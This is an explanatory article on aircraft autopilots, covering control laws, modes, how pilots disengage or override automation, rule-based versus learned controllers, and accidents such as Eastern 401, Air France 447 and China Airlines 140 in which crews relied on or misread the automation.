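# Autopilots in aviation: overreliance, human override, and the difference between rule-based and learned systems

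## How an autopilot flies an aircraft and how pilots take over from it

An autopilot moves an aircraft's flight controls to reach or hold targets such as an altitude, a heading or a flight path. Nearly all large airliners have one, and crews use it for most of a normal flight. It relieves pilots of continuous hand flying, but they are still responsible for checking that the aircraft goes where it should and stepping in when it does not.

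A crew may trust the automation more than its reliability or purpose justifies, and so miss its errors or fail to correct them. This is usually called overreliance. A crew may also lack controllability, the practical ability to notice, stop and replace what the automation is doing in the time available. Researchers are now building autopilots that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers, and a common worry is that pilots would find these harder to override.

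Airline cockpits normally have two pilots, a "pilot flying" and a "pilot monitoring". *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance to airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), states that the pilot flying is "always controlling the airplane whether autoflight systems are on or off". It describes monitoring as comparing what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, and says that a difference should trigger a correction. Pilots therefore need to know what the autopilot should do next in order to monitor it.

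Wang, an executive at a company that develops autonomous aircraft, writes in *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation*, an article for Transport Canada, that one of the first autopilots was Lawrence Sperry's 1912 gyroscopic stabiliser, which held heading and altitude. Sperry demonstrated it in Paris in 1914 by flying with his hands visibly off the controls. By 1947 a US Air Force C-53 had crossed the Atlantic on autopilot, including take-off and landing. Later systems could follow a whole route. Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022), the manufacturer's briefing note for crews, describes this change in the company's own aircraft. On early A300s, the autopilot and thrust control were only partly linked, and pilots selected each vertical target themselves. On the A320 and its successors, a computer can supply both lateral and vertical guidance in every phase of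 flight.

### The layers of automation

Both pilots and autopilots fly an aircraft through its engines and control surfaces. The elevator on the tail pitches the nose up or down, the ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft, and the rudder yaws it left or right. Older designs connect these surfaces to the pilot's controls through cables and hydraulics. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick or wheel sends an electrical signal to computers, which use equations called control laws to convert the signal into movement of the surfaces.

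Some manufacturers build envelope protection into those control laws. It resists or blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside set limits, such as those on speed, bank or angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air, which causes a stall if too large). In its safety magazine, Airbus calls this protection the third barrier against loss of control in flight on the newest generation of jets.

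The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots of smaller aircraft, divides the autopilot into servos and a flight director. The servos are electrically driven actuators that move the control surfaces. The flight director is the computer that calculates how far to pitch and roll and displays the result as command bars on the attitude indicator. A pilot can switch the autopilot off and fly by hand, keeping the aircraft symbol on the bars. Garmin's *Autopilot, Yaw Damper, and Automatic Trim Operation*, a manual from a maker of cockpit electronics, describes the same arrangement, with a separate yaw damper working the rudder. The FAA warns that with this arrangement pilots sometimes lose track of whether the autopilot is following the command bars or they should be doing so themselves.

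A separate system, the autothrottle, controls engine thrust; Airbus calls it autothrust. The thrust levers move as the system changes power on Boeing aircraft but stay still on Airbus aircraft. This is one of several differences in how the two manufacturers let pilots see what the automation is doing and override it.

The flight management computer stores the route, with the speeds and altitude limits along it, and guides the autopilot and autothrottle. Airbus calls this guidance "managed", and calls guidance from targets the pilot dials into a panel "selected". The panel is suited to immediate changes and the computer's keyboard to longer-term ones. To use the keyboard, the pilot has to look down from the main displays.

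When pilots switch off the autopilot, the fly-by-wire laws keep working, including any envelope protection within them. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which advises manufacturers on certification, treats a component as part of the primary controls if it stays mechanically connected to the flight controls when the guidance system is not in use.

### One altitude-hold calculation

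Suppose the autopilot is holding 10,000 ft. The aircraft is at 9,900 ft, so it is 100 ft low, and it is climbing at 500 ft/min. A simple altitude-hold law computes a pitch command from those two measurements:

pitch command (degrees) = 0.02 × height below target (ft) − 0.002 × climb rate (ft/min)

The numbers are illustrative, and the command is relative to the pitch attitude that gives level flight. The factor of 0.02 degrees per foot, called the gain, turns 100 ft of error into 2 degrees nose up. The other term, damping, subtracts 1 degree at 500 ft/min, so the command is 1 degree nose up.

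| Height below target | Climb rate | Gain term | Damping term | Pitch command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 ft | 500 ft/min | +2.0° | −1.0° | 1.0° up |
| 50 ft | 250 ft/min | +1.0° | −0.5° | 0.5° up |
| 50 ft | 500 ft/min | +1.0° | −1.0° | 0° |
| 20 ft | 500 ft/min | +0.4° | −1.0° | 0.6° down |

The last row shows the effect of damping. The aircraft is still below its target altitude, but the autopilot commands nose down because at that climb rate the aircraft would otherwise overshoot.

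MIT OpenCourseWare's *Aircraft Longitudinal Autopilots* (2004), a set of lecture notes, links pitch to height. The rate of climb is roughly the airspeed multiplied by the sine of the flight path angle, which is the pitch angle minus the angle of attack. At 250 knots, one degree of flight path is worth about 440 ft/min, so the 1-degree command slightly flattens the 500 ft/min climb. The equations in the notes also show that the aircraft sinks a little before it climbs, because the elevator raises the nose by pushing the tail down. This is one reason an engineer cannot simply raise the gain to get a faster response.

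The autopilot's formula for holding altitude does not include airspeed. The FAA warns that an aircraft without an autothrottle will stall if the pilot levels off from a descent and forgets to restore cruise power, because the autopilot, though calculating correctly, keeps raising the nose to hold the altitude. For airliners, US regulations require some means of keeping the guidance system from flying the aircraft to an unsafe speed (*Flight guidance system*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules).

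### How modes change the target

A mode is a named state of the automation that determines its target and how it reaches that target. Altitude hold is one mode. A pilot who wants to climb from 5,000 to 7,000 ft will usually start in another mode, vertical speed.

The pilot sets 7,000 ft in the altitude selector, selects a climb rate of 500 ft/min and engages vertical speed mode. Altitude hold is now "armed", meaning it will engage by itself later. For most of the climb, the autopilot corrects only the difference between the actual climb rate and 500 ft/min. Close to 7,000 ft, it switches to a short capture phase that levels the aircraft off. Altitude hold then engages, using a law like the one above with 7,000 ft as its target.

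The FAA notes that if the pilot changes a setting during the capture phase, the change usually cancels the capture, and the aircraft climbs past the selected altitude. The most common error in climbs and descents is failing to arm the altitude mode at all. In both cases, the autopilot follows the logic of its current mode while the pilot has a different mode in mind. A crew's false belief about which mode is active or what that mode will do is called mode confusion.

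Modes also determine whether the elevator or the thrust controls speed. According to Airbus, the autopilot uses the elevator to hold speed in a climb at fixed thrust or a descent at idle. In cruise or on approach, it uses the elevator to hold the altitude or path, and the autothrust holds the speed. So when the autopilot lowers the nose in an idle descent, it may be correcting the speed, while on approach it would be correcting the path. The FAA advises manufacturers to make incompatible combinations impossible to select, such as commanding speed through the elevator and the thrust at once.

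Pilots read the modes from a strip of text on the main display called the flight mode annunciator. The rule in the eCFR requires an indication of the current mode, any armed modes, and transitions and reversions. The position of a selector switch does not count as that indication, because the mode can change without anyone touching a switch, as it does in the climb to 7,000 ft.

### Ways to take over

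Pilots can disconnect the automation, switch it to a simpler mode or leave it alone, and the FAA gives airlines an example of each. In the first, a pilot enters a route change and expects a level right turn at constant speed, but the aircraft rolls left, adds power and pitches up, so the pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and flies by hand. In the second, vertical guidance from the flight management computer is not holding the intended path, so the pilot changes to a simpler mode, such as vertical speed, and leaves the autopilot on. In the third, the aircraft dips below its glidepath and loses speed just as the guidance switches to wind-shear escape commands, and the pilot decides not to interfere.

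Airbus recommends the same step-by-step reduction in automation, from managed to selected guidance and then to hand flying. It also tells crews not to reprogram the computer when they are unsure of the flight path. Typing takes a pilot's attention away from flying.

**Disengaging** the automation switches it off, usually with a button on the control wheel or stick. The eCFR rule requires one such button for each pilot, within reach while that pilot is holding the controls, and another on the thrust levers for the autothrottle. The FAA adds that a pilot should be able to find the button without looking and press it without changing grip. Visual and audible warnings must follow disengagement, because a pilot has to fly the aircraft from that moment. The change of control should also be smooth. If the autopilot has been holding the aircraft against a growing imbalance, disengaging it can make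 the aircraft lurch. Under a principle it calls "bark before bite", the FAA wants the crew alerted before this happens.

**Overriding** means imposing the pilot's command over the automation's, whether or not the automation is still on. The FAA uses the word more narrowly, for an action that opposes or alters what the system is doing without first disengaging it. Pilots usually do this by applying force to the controls. On many small aircraft, the servo drives the controls through a clutch that slips when the pilot pulls or pushes firmly. An older US rule for small aircraft, *Automatic pilot system* in the Code of Federal Regulations, let designers choose between an autopilot that pilots could disengage quickly and one that a single pilot could overpower.

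On airliners, a hard enough push on the controls can disengage the autopilot. The FAA mentions 25 lb at the column or wheel as a level that has proved significant on some types, with higher forces acceptable on approach, where an accidental disconnection would do more harm. A lighter push can leave the autopilot engaged and working against the pilot. If a pilot pushes the column forward to lower the nose while altitude hold is engaged, the autopilot commands nose up as the aircraft leaves its altitude. The automatic trim, which adjusts the tail so that the controls need no steady force, may also run nose up, and that trim remains when the pilot lets go or the autopilot disconnects. The FAA tells pilots of small aircraft never to "help" an autopilot in this way, since doing so has more than once ended in total loss of control and a crash.

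Certification rules for large aircraft require that the autopilot not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force. But Airbus tells its crews not to override the autopilot or autothrust by hand, and to press the disconnect button if either runs away. These positions are compatible because certification has to allow for a pilot who pushes by instinct, while training tries to make pressing the button instinctive. Wang's article leaves open whether designers should consider it safer to override a system that is still engaged or to disengage it. The FAA supports allowing an override with the example of a collision-avoidance warning that requires a rapid and forceful response.

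Pilots can override the autothrottle by moving the thrust levers. The FAA says a pilot should be able to do this with one hand, and the system may either stay engaged or disengage with an alert. If it stays engaged, there is a similar risk that it will resume its own thrust setting once the pilot lets go.

Cutting electrical power to the autopilot is a last resort. A short circuit can leave a servo running after its control panel can no longer control it, and in a small aircraft the pilot may then have to pull a circuit breaker. The FAA cautions that a breaker often powers more equipment than its label suggests, and advises pulling one only when the flight manual directs it. For airliners, the FAA does not accept circuit breakers as a way to disengage the autopilot, but it does accept alternatives such as the autopilot's engagement switch, a bar on the mode panel or the trim switch on the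 control column.

### Rule-based and learned controllers

An engineer chose the gain and the damping in the altitude-hold law and can explain what each does. This is a rule-based system, meaning its behaviour comes from control laws and logic that people wrote down. Many such laws are forms of PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control. The gain term is the proportional part, and the damping term is the derivative part. An integral part would add a correction that grows slowly while an error persists.

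A learned system's behaviour comes from a model fitted to data or trained by trial and error. The model is usually a neural network, a chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. *Autonomous flight cycles and extreme landings of airliners beyond the current limits* (Baomar and Bentley, 2021) describes one such system built at University College London. An experienced airline captain flew a simulated airliner while software exchanged data with the simulator every tenth of a second and recorded the state of the flight and the captain's control inputs. Training then adjusted each network's weights until its output for a given flight state came close to the captain's action. The system uses 22 small networks, with different ones for the elevator, throttle, flaps and so on.

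If the aircraft were 100 ft low and climbing at 500 ft/min, such a network would produce an elevator command much like the captain's in similar states. Nobody wrote 0.02 degrees per foot into it, and there may be no single weight that corresponds to that figure. Baomar and Bentley argue that engineers cannot foresee every combination of wind and turbulence and write a rule for each, whereas a network can learn a skill that the captain might struggle to put into words. But no document specifies what the command should be in a state unlike any in the demonstrations.

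Baomar and Bentley argue that small, separate networks avoid the "black box" problem of large ones. They are partly right, because an engineer could trace a bad flap setting to the flap network and test that network alone. Explaining why the network produced that setting would still be harder than looking up a gain in a conventional controller.

In *Pilotless*, an opinion column in FLYING Magazine, Peter Garrison gives the popular version of the contrast between "if, then, else" rules, which fail when the programmers have overlooked something, and neural networks, which would practise rare emergencies thousands of times in simulation, with a score for each outcome. He adds that the learning never stops, but that is a design choice. Baomar and Bentley trained their networks offline, before the system took control. Some researchers keep the PID controller and tune it with a network or another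 adaptive method, so "learned" can describe one component of an otherwise conventional autopilot. Any of these designs could have the familiar disconnect button, but the design may affect how readily a pilot can tell when to press it.

### Three meanings of "predictive"

People sometimes call learned autopilots predictive, and the word causes trouble because aviation and control engineering already use it for other things.

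In machine learning, a prediction is a model's output for a given input. A network trained on the captain's flying predicts the elevator movement the captain would have made. The prediction is about the present moment and is used directly to control the aircraft.

Cockpit displays can also show pilots a prediction. One example is the speed trend, which Airbus lists among the things crews should watch. It is an arrow on the speed scale that typically points to the speed the aircraft will reach in ten seconds if it keeps accelerating at the present rate. The pilot decides how to respond. Such forecasts may well make supervision easier.

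Model predictive control chooses commands by looking ahead. At each step, the computer uses a model of the aircraft to predict what several seconds of possible control movements would do. It selects the sequence that best meets a set criterion, such as the smallest sum of squared altitude errors plus a penalty for large control movements, subject to limits on speed and pitch. It applies only the first movement, then measures the aircraft's state again and repeats the calculation. The model may be a neural network, or it may consist entirely of equations written by engineers, in which case the controller looks ahead without having learned anything. Anyone arguing that predictive autopilots are harder to override needs to specify which kind of model they mean.

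### Written rules can still be hard to follow

A rule-based autopilot can still be hard to understand from the cockpit. Engineers can inspect every line of its logic, but a pilot in flight sees a few abbreviations on a display and has to work out the rest from memory. The FAA observed in 2014 that digital systems with more modes, and more automatic changes between them, had replaced simple, dedicated devices, and that these systems could confuse crews unless designers took care to prevent it.

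Two otherwise identical small aeroplanes can carry autopilots with very different functions, according to the FAA, and some flight directors cancel altitude hold when the pilot engages the autopilot. A pilot who sets an altitude, sees the mode appear on the display and then switches on the autopilot may have nothing holding the altitude.

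## Accidents in which crews relied on or misread the automation

Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, crashed into the Everglades on the night of 29 December 1972. The pilots believed that the autopilot was keeping them at 2,000 ft, but it was holding only the pitch of the nose, and the aircraft was descending.

### Eastern 401: altitude hold drops out

On approach to Miami, the green light for the nose landing gear did not come on because both of its bulbs had burned out. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 ft and flew west while they investigated, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The first officer then tried to refit the light's jammed lens with the captain's help, and the flight engineer climbed down into a bay under the cockpit to look at the gear.

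In its basic mode, control wheel steering, the L-1011's autopilot held the aircraft's current attitude, which a pilot could change by pressing lightly on the wheel. Altitude hold could operate alongside this mode, but a push or pull of 15 to 20 lb on the column cancelled altitude hold. When this happened, the autopilot's lever did not move and no disconnect warning came on. The only normal signs were that a light on the panel went out and "ALT" disappeared from the mode displays.

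In *Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the US National Transportation Safety Board reported a small jolt in the flight data 288 seconds before impact, as the captain was telling the flight engineer to go below. The captain may have disengaged altitude hold by leaning on the control column as he turned to speak. The aircraft lost 100 ft, and about 30 seconds passed before a pilot corrected it. At about the same time, the first officer set a new heading on the autopilot's panel, so the Board thought he should have known which functions were on.

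Someone began pulling back the throttles 160 seconds before the crash. The autothrottle was not in use, and the Board thought a pilot had most likely noticed the speed increasing and corrected it by looking only at the airspeed indicator. The autopilot was in control wheel steering mode, so it held the same pitch attitude as thrust fell, and the aircraft descended. In altitude hold, it would have raised the nose to compensate for the lost thrust.

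A half-second chime sounded 94 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was 250 ft off its selected altitude, but nobody mentioned it. About a minute later, an air traffic controller noticed a reading of 900 ft on his radar and asked how things were coming along. He knew the display was sometimes briefly wrong, and the crew's calm reply reassured him. The first officer noticed the altitude only seven seconds before the crash, which killed 101 of the 176 people on board, including two who died later.

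The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes, but its analysis spread responsibility beyond the crew. Eastern did not allow its pilots to fly in control wheel steering, so they had little chance to learn how small a force would change the aircraft's attitude. Pilots also testified that they depended on the autopilot more than its designers and certifiers had expected. The Board already called this "overreliance" and expected it to grow as the equipment became more reliable.

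### China Airlines 006 and Sriwijaya 182: the autopilot hides an imbalance

A glance at the altimeter would have revealed the problem on Eastern 401. On China Airlines 006, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985, the autopilot was compensating for the fault, so the main instruments looked almost normal for more than two minutes.

The aircraft was at 41,000 ft when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. The engine stopped producing power altogether about a minute and a half later. The extra thrust on the left tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder. It used the ailerons and spoilers (panels on the wing that help the aircraft roll), turning the control wheel further and further left. The flight data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing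 747-SP, N4522V, 300 Nautical Miles Northwest of San Francisco* (1986) show how long this worked:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

Up to 10:14, the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. Apart from the falling airspeed, the turned wheel was the only sign that the autopilot was reaching the limit of its control, and pilots do not normally check the wheel when they scan the instruments. If the captain had been flying by hand, he would have had to hold the wheel over himself. The autopilot could make no further correction during the last 67 seconds before he disconnected it.

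The captain knew that the engine had failed, and the first officer had told him that the speed was dropping. He tried to lower the nose through the autopilot, then disconnected it at 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster. He was watching the airspeed indicator so closely that he had missed the bank shown on the attitude indicator beside it. Nobody had applied rudder, although the captain's training called for it. The aircraft rolled all the way round and lost about 31,000 ft in under two and a half minutes. The captain regained control only after it came out of cloud and he could see the horizon. Large pieces of the tail had broken off, but everyone survived, two with serious injuries.

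The NTSB is inconsistent about how much overreliance mattered. In its formal verdict, the Board blames the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and lists overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. In its analysis, it calls that overreliance causal, because the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". The Board also considered fatigue, because it was after two in the morning in Taipei, but decided the captain had been alert. The report contains no recommendations. The FAA's later principle of "bark before bite" directly addresses this kind of failure.

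The second case is Sriwijaya Air 182, a Boeing 737-500 that crashed into the Java Sea on 9 January 2021, less than five minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. During the climb, the autothrottle commanded a reduction in power, but the right thrust lever did not move back, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service. The left lever moved too far back, according to the lead investigator, cited in DW's *Indonesia plane crash* (2021). As a result, the difference in thrust between the right engine and the weaker left engine kept growing while the autopilot flew a turn.

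The aircraft had a monitor that should have detected the uneven thrust from the position of the spoilers and then disengaged the autothrottle. The spoilers move when the autopilot corrects a roll, so checking their position is a sensible way to catch uneven thrust that the autopilot is masking. But the investigators believed that a wrong spoiler signal had kept the monitor from acting when it should have. AINonline's *SJ-182 Crash Highlights Throttle Failure and Crew Error* (2022) reports that the autopilot disengaged at about 10,700 ft and the aircraft rolled more than 45 degrees to the left. The *Final Report B735 (PK-CLC), en-route, NNW of Jakarta Indonesia, 9 January 2021* (2022), from the Indonesian accident investigators (KNKT), puts the time from the start of the descent to impact at 23 seconds.

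KNKT attributed the loss of control to the pilots' inattention to their main flight instruments. The reason for their inattention is less clear. The cockpit recorder had not picked up the captain's voice, which limited the analysis, as Reuters reported in The Daily Star's *2021 Sriwijaya air crash*. The crew's trust in the autothrottle is inferred from their failure to react to it. They had little reason to trust it, since the maintenance logs showed 65 reports of autothrottle trouble since 2013. *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* (AviationPros, 2022) reports that the airline's mechanics stopped looking for the cause when their test equipment showed no faults. KNKT counted the unresolved fault as a contributing factor.

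The South China Morning Post's *Indonesian air crash killed 62* notes that a 737 is allowed to fly without a working autothrottle because pilots can move the thrust levers by hand. That reasoning applies to an autothrottle that is switched off, but one that moves only one of the two levers is worse than none, because the crew may be relying on it to control the thrust.

### Turkish 1951 and Asiana 214: nobody is holding the speed

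Two other crews flew approaches in which the autothrottle had stopped holding the speed. On Turkish Airlines 1951, a false measurement caused this. On Asiana 214, the autothrottle worked as designed, but the pilot expected it to behave differently.

The Turkish aircraft, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 with 135 people on board. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The autothrottle normally took its height from the left one, while the autopilot in use took its height from the right. During the approach the left altimeter began to read −8 ft. The system did not recognise this as an error, so the autothrottle never switched to the right altimeter.

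The autothrottle normally cuts the thrust to idle just before touchdown, when the aircraft is below 27 ft with the flaps out, but it now did so while the aircraft was still high above the ground. The autopilot was receiving the correct height from a separate altimeter, so it kept following the glidepath and raised the nose to maintain lift as the speed fell. Each system responded appropriately to its own altimeter reading, but the combination of idle thrust and a rising nose was bringing the aircraft towards a stall.

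The way air traffic control had lined up the aircraft made this hard to notice. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the crew had to join the glidepath from above, so they needed to lose both speed and height and would have expected idle thrust at that point. The first sign of trouble was the word "RETARD" on the mode display. The speed dropped below the selected 144 knots at 750 ft, and at 126 knots the frame of the airspeed indicator changed colour and began to flash.

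None of the three pilots reacted. The captain was also instructing the first officer, who was new to the airline, and the crew was still working through the landing checklist. The third pilot, a safety observer, was passing messages to the cabin crew. The Board found that nobody was closely watching the speed and attitude for about 24 seconds. Then, at 460 ft, the stick shaker activated, vibrating the control column to warn of an approaching stall.

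The first officer at once pushed the control column and the thrust levers forward. The captain then took control, which probably interrupted the first officer. The autothrottle was still engaged and pulled the levers back to idle. Someone then disconnected it, but nobody immediately added thrust. The levers went fully forward nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled about 350 ft above the ground, too low to recover. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

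Boeing and the Dutch Safety Board disagreed about what pilots could reasonably be expected to notice. In 2004 Boeing had reviewed two incidents in which the autothrottle made the same error, at 2,100 ft and 1,200 ft. After simulator tests and a statistical analysis, it concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to intervene. Reuters' *Altimeter triggered Turkish crash, says Dutch safety board* reported that days after the crash, Boeing reminded 737 operators to watch their primary flight instruments carefully. Boeing also told the Board that a checklist for the fault would not be practical, since no alert would prompt the crew to use it.

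The Board replied that Boeing should have told pilots about the problem in 2004. The crew could not have known that the left altimeter was feeding the autothrottle a false height, because neither their manuals nor their training covered it. The Board also criticised the crew for not abandoning the approach at 1,000 ft, when they had not finished preparing to land. Boeing was right that the cockpit showed the falling speed. But its argument about the checklist also counts against it, because pilots can detect a fault that produces no alert only through its effects, and these pilots had less than half a minute to do so. Few pilots had reported such faults, which made it harder for Boeing to judge the risk.

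Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of its 291 passengers died. The crew had started the approach too high, and the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change to descend. The altitude set on the panel was higher than the aircraft's, so the automation began to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This switched the autothrottle to "hold", in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them and does not control the speed. He kept flying as though it would add thrust when the speed got low.

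AINonline's *Asiana 214* reports that the aircraft sank below the glidepath near the end of the approach, and that the pilot flying kept pulling back to raise the nose, which slowed it further. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. The instructor in the right-hand seat advanced the throttles seven seconds before impact, just as the stick shaker activated, and only then called for a go-around. By then the aircraft could no longer climb away, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

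The NTSB listed the crew's mismanagement of the descent first in its probable cause, which also included poor monitoring of the airspeed, a late go-around and the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control". It also found that Boeing's documentation inadequately described a complex system. Christopher Hart, the Board's acting chairman, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014). Better monitoring alone would not have corrected the pilot's misunderstanding, but it could have caught the result in time.

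### Air France 447: the autopilot hands back control

On the night of 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 ft on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain was on his rest break. The autopilot switched itself off, rather than masking a fault or changing modes unnoticed.

Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that sense airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, and the measured speeds no longer matched. At 02:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, and the flight control computers switched from their normal control law to a reduced one called alternate law, which lacks the envelope protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back.

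The co-pilots therefore had to hand fly at high altitude without reliable airspeed. The aircraft was still in steady flight, but they could now stall it. The standard response to unreliable airspeed is to hold a known pitch attitude and thrust, but the crew never connected the loss of speed information with that procedure, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up instead. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, lists the missed procedure and the destabilising control inputs among the steps that led to the accident.

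The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 ft, losing speed. The stall warning sounded, but the pilot kept making nose-up inputs and the wing stalled. The aircraft began to fall with its nose still high. A stalled aircraft recovers when the pilot lowers the nose, because this reduces the angle of attack.

Then the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. The warning depends on measurements of the angle of attack, which the computers reject when the indicated speed is below 60 knots. With the nose so high, the indicated speed had fallen below that. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right action, the indicated speed rose, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. Pulling back could silence it. The captain returned to the cockpit but did not work out what was happening in time. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half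 minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

Few people now dispute this sequence of events, but the argument over responsibility has lasted 17 years. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible". ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because nobody could prove their mistakes had caused the crash. The appeal judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) reports that the prosecution based its case on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents.

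MercoPress' *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2026) reported that both companies blamed pilot error and said they would appeal. The BEA investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign liability, so its account of the pilots' errors is compatible with the court's finding that the companies had left them unprepared.

Whether this accident involved overreliance is debatable. The co-pilots knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, and they had not been trusting a faulty one. The charge arguably fits the wider system better, because it relied on automation to fly the cruise and on pilots to take over without warning in conditions they had hardly practised.

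### Four mechanisms

These six accidents involve four different mechanisms, and most of the accidents involve more than one.

| Mechanism | Clearest case | Also present in | What the crew could have noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnoticed mode change | Eastern 401 | Turkish 1951, Asiana 214 | A changed or missing word on the mode display |
| Masking | China Airlines 006 | Sriwijaya 182, Turkish 1951 | A turned wheel, uneven thrust levers or a rising nose |
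| False expectation | Asiana 214 | Eastern 401, Turkish 1951 | Speed or altitude moving away from its target |
| Abrupt handback | Air France 447 | China Airlines 006 | The disconnection itself |

China Airlines 006 belongs in the last row because masking can cause an abrupt handback. By the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft had banked 64 degrees without his knowing. Taking over earlier would probably have prevented the accident. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected on its own while the aircraft was still flying steadily, and the pilots needed to do very little for the first few seconds.

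Having more time did not reliably help, because crews could respond only once somebody noticed the problem. The Eastern crew had almost five minutes and the Asiana crew had 11 seconds from the low-speed alert, yet both acted with about seven seconds left. A lack of warnings does not fully explain the accidents either, since the Eastern crew missed a chime, the Turkish crew missed a flashing speed display and the Air France crew did not act on a stall warning. The case for an extra alert is strongest where the automation masks a problem, because the instruments that pilots normally watch can look normal until the automation can no longer compensate.

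Unlike at Nagoya, on Qantas 72 and in the two 737 MAX crashes, the automation in these accidents did not act against the pilots, except when the Turkish autothrottle pulled the levers back. A pilot who noticed the problem in time could have taken over by ordinary means, which is partly why investigators single out crew error. But accident reports cover only the flights on which nobody noticed soon enough, so they do not show how often crews catch the same problems.

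Particle.news' *ATSB Finds Alliance E190 Gear Omission Sent Autopilot Toward Cairns Terrain* summarises the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on a July 2025 incident. An Alliance Airlines Embraer E190 left Cairns at night with 94 people on board, and its distracted crew forgot to raise the landing gear. Unexpected chimes and a flight director cue then prompted the first officer to engage the autopilot, which began turning right towards higher ground until the captain corrected it. The crew eventually raised the gear while flying faster than the maximum speed for retracting it, but the flight ended safely and an inspection found no damage.

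Two months later, the autopilot of a Boeing 767 freighter pitched the nose down while joining the glidepath at Sydney. The ATSB's *Flight below minimum altitude* (2026) records that the descent set off an air traffic control altitude warning before the crew disconnected the autopilot. They levelled off at 1,700 ft, about 1,000 ft below the glidepath.

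## Accidents in which the automation worked against the crew

Some crews have quickly noticed that an aircraft was not going where they wanted, pushed or pulled on the controls to correct it, and still lost control. At Nagoya in 1994, the unwanted commands came from the autopilot. On Qantas 72 and in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they came from flight-control functions that operate while a pilot is flying by hand, so disconnecting the autopilot could not have stopped them.

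### China Airlines 140: pushing against the trim

China Airlines 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, was on approach to Nagoya on 26 April 1994 with the first officer flying by hand. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, he accidentally triggered the throttle-mounted go-around lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing, as the aircraft descended through 1,000 ft. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above the glidepath. The flight director also switched to go-around mode, and the crew engaged the autopilots without cancelling it, so the autopilots commanded a climb while the pilots were trying to land.

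On the captain's instructions, the first officer pushed the control wheel forward against strong resistance, which moved the elevator nose down. This kept the aircraft from climbing as go-around mode required, so the autopilot's automatic trim slowly tilted the stabiliser, the much larger tail surface to which the elevator is attached, nose up. For a while the effects of the two surfaces largely cancelled out and the approach continued. But the stabiliser kept moving as the first officer pushed, until it was fully nose up. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission noted in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) that no alert directly warned the crew of the stabiliser's movement.

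The autopilots disengaged at about 700 ft, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the angle of attack rose, an automatic function called alpha floor applied full thrust to prevent a stall. The engines hang below the wing, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and decided to go around. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

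Pushing hard enough on the control column disconnects many autopilots. On this A300, in land and go-around modes, it overpowered the autopilot's elevator command but left the autopilot engaged and trimming. Japan Air System, which flew the same type, cautioned its pilots about this in its operating manual. If the controls behaved abnormally, pilots were to check whether the autopilot was on and, if so, disconnect it. The Commission found that the crew of Flight 140 did not sufficiently understand the override function, and that unclear descriptions in Airbus' manual had contributed to this.

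Airbus had already designed a change to the flight control computers, Service Bulletin A300-22-6021, so that force on the wheel would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 ft. The crew was pushing between about 1,000 and 700 ft, so the modified computers would probably have disconnected the autopilot before the stabiliser had moved far. The Commission listed three facts about the change among the causes: China Airlines had not yet fitted it to this aircraft, Airbus had classed it as "Recommended" and not "Mandatory", and the French authorities had not promptly ordered it.

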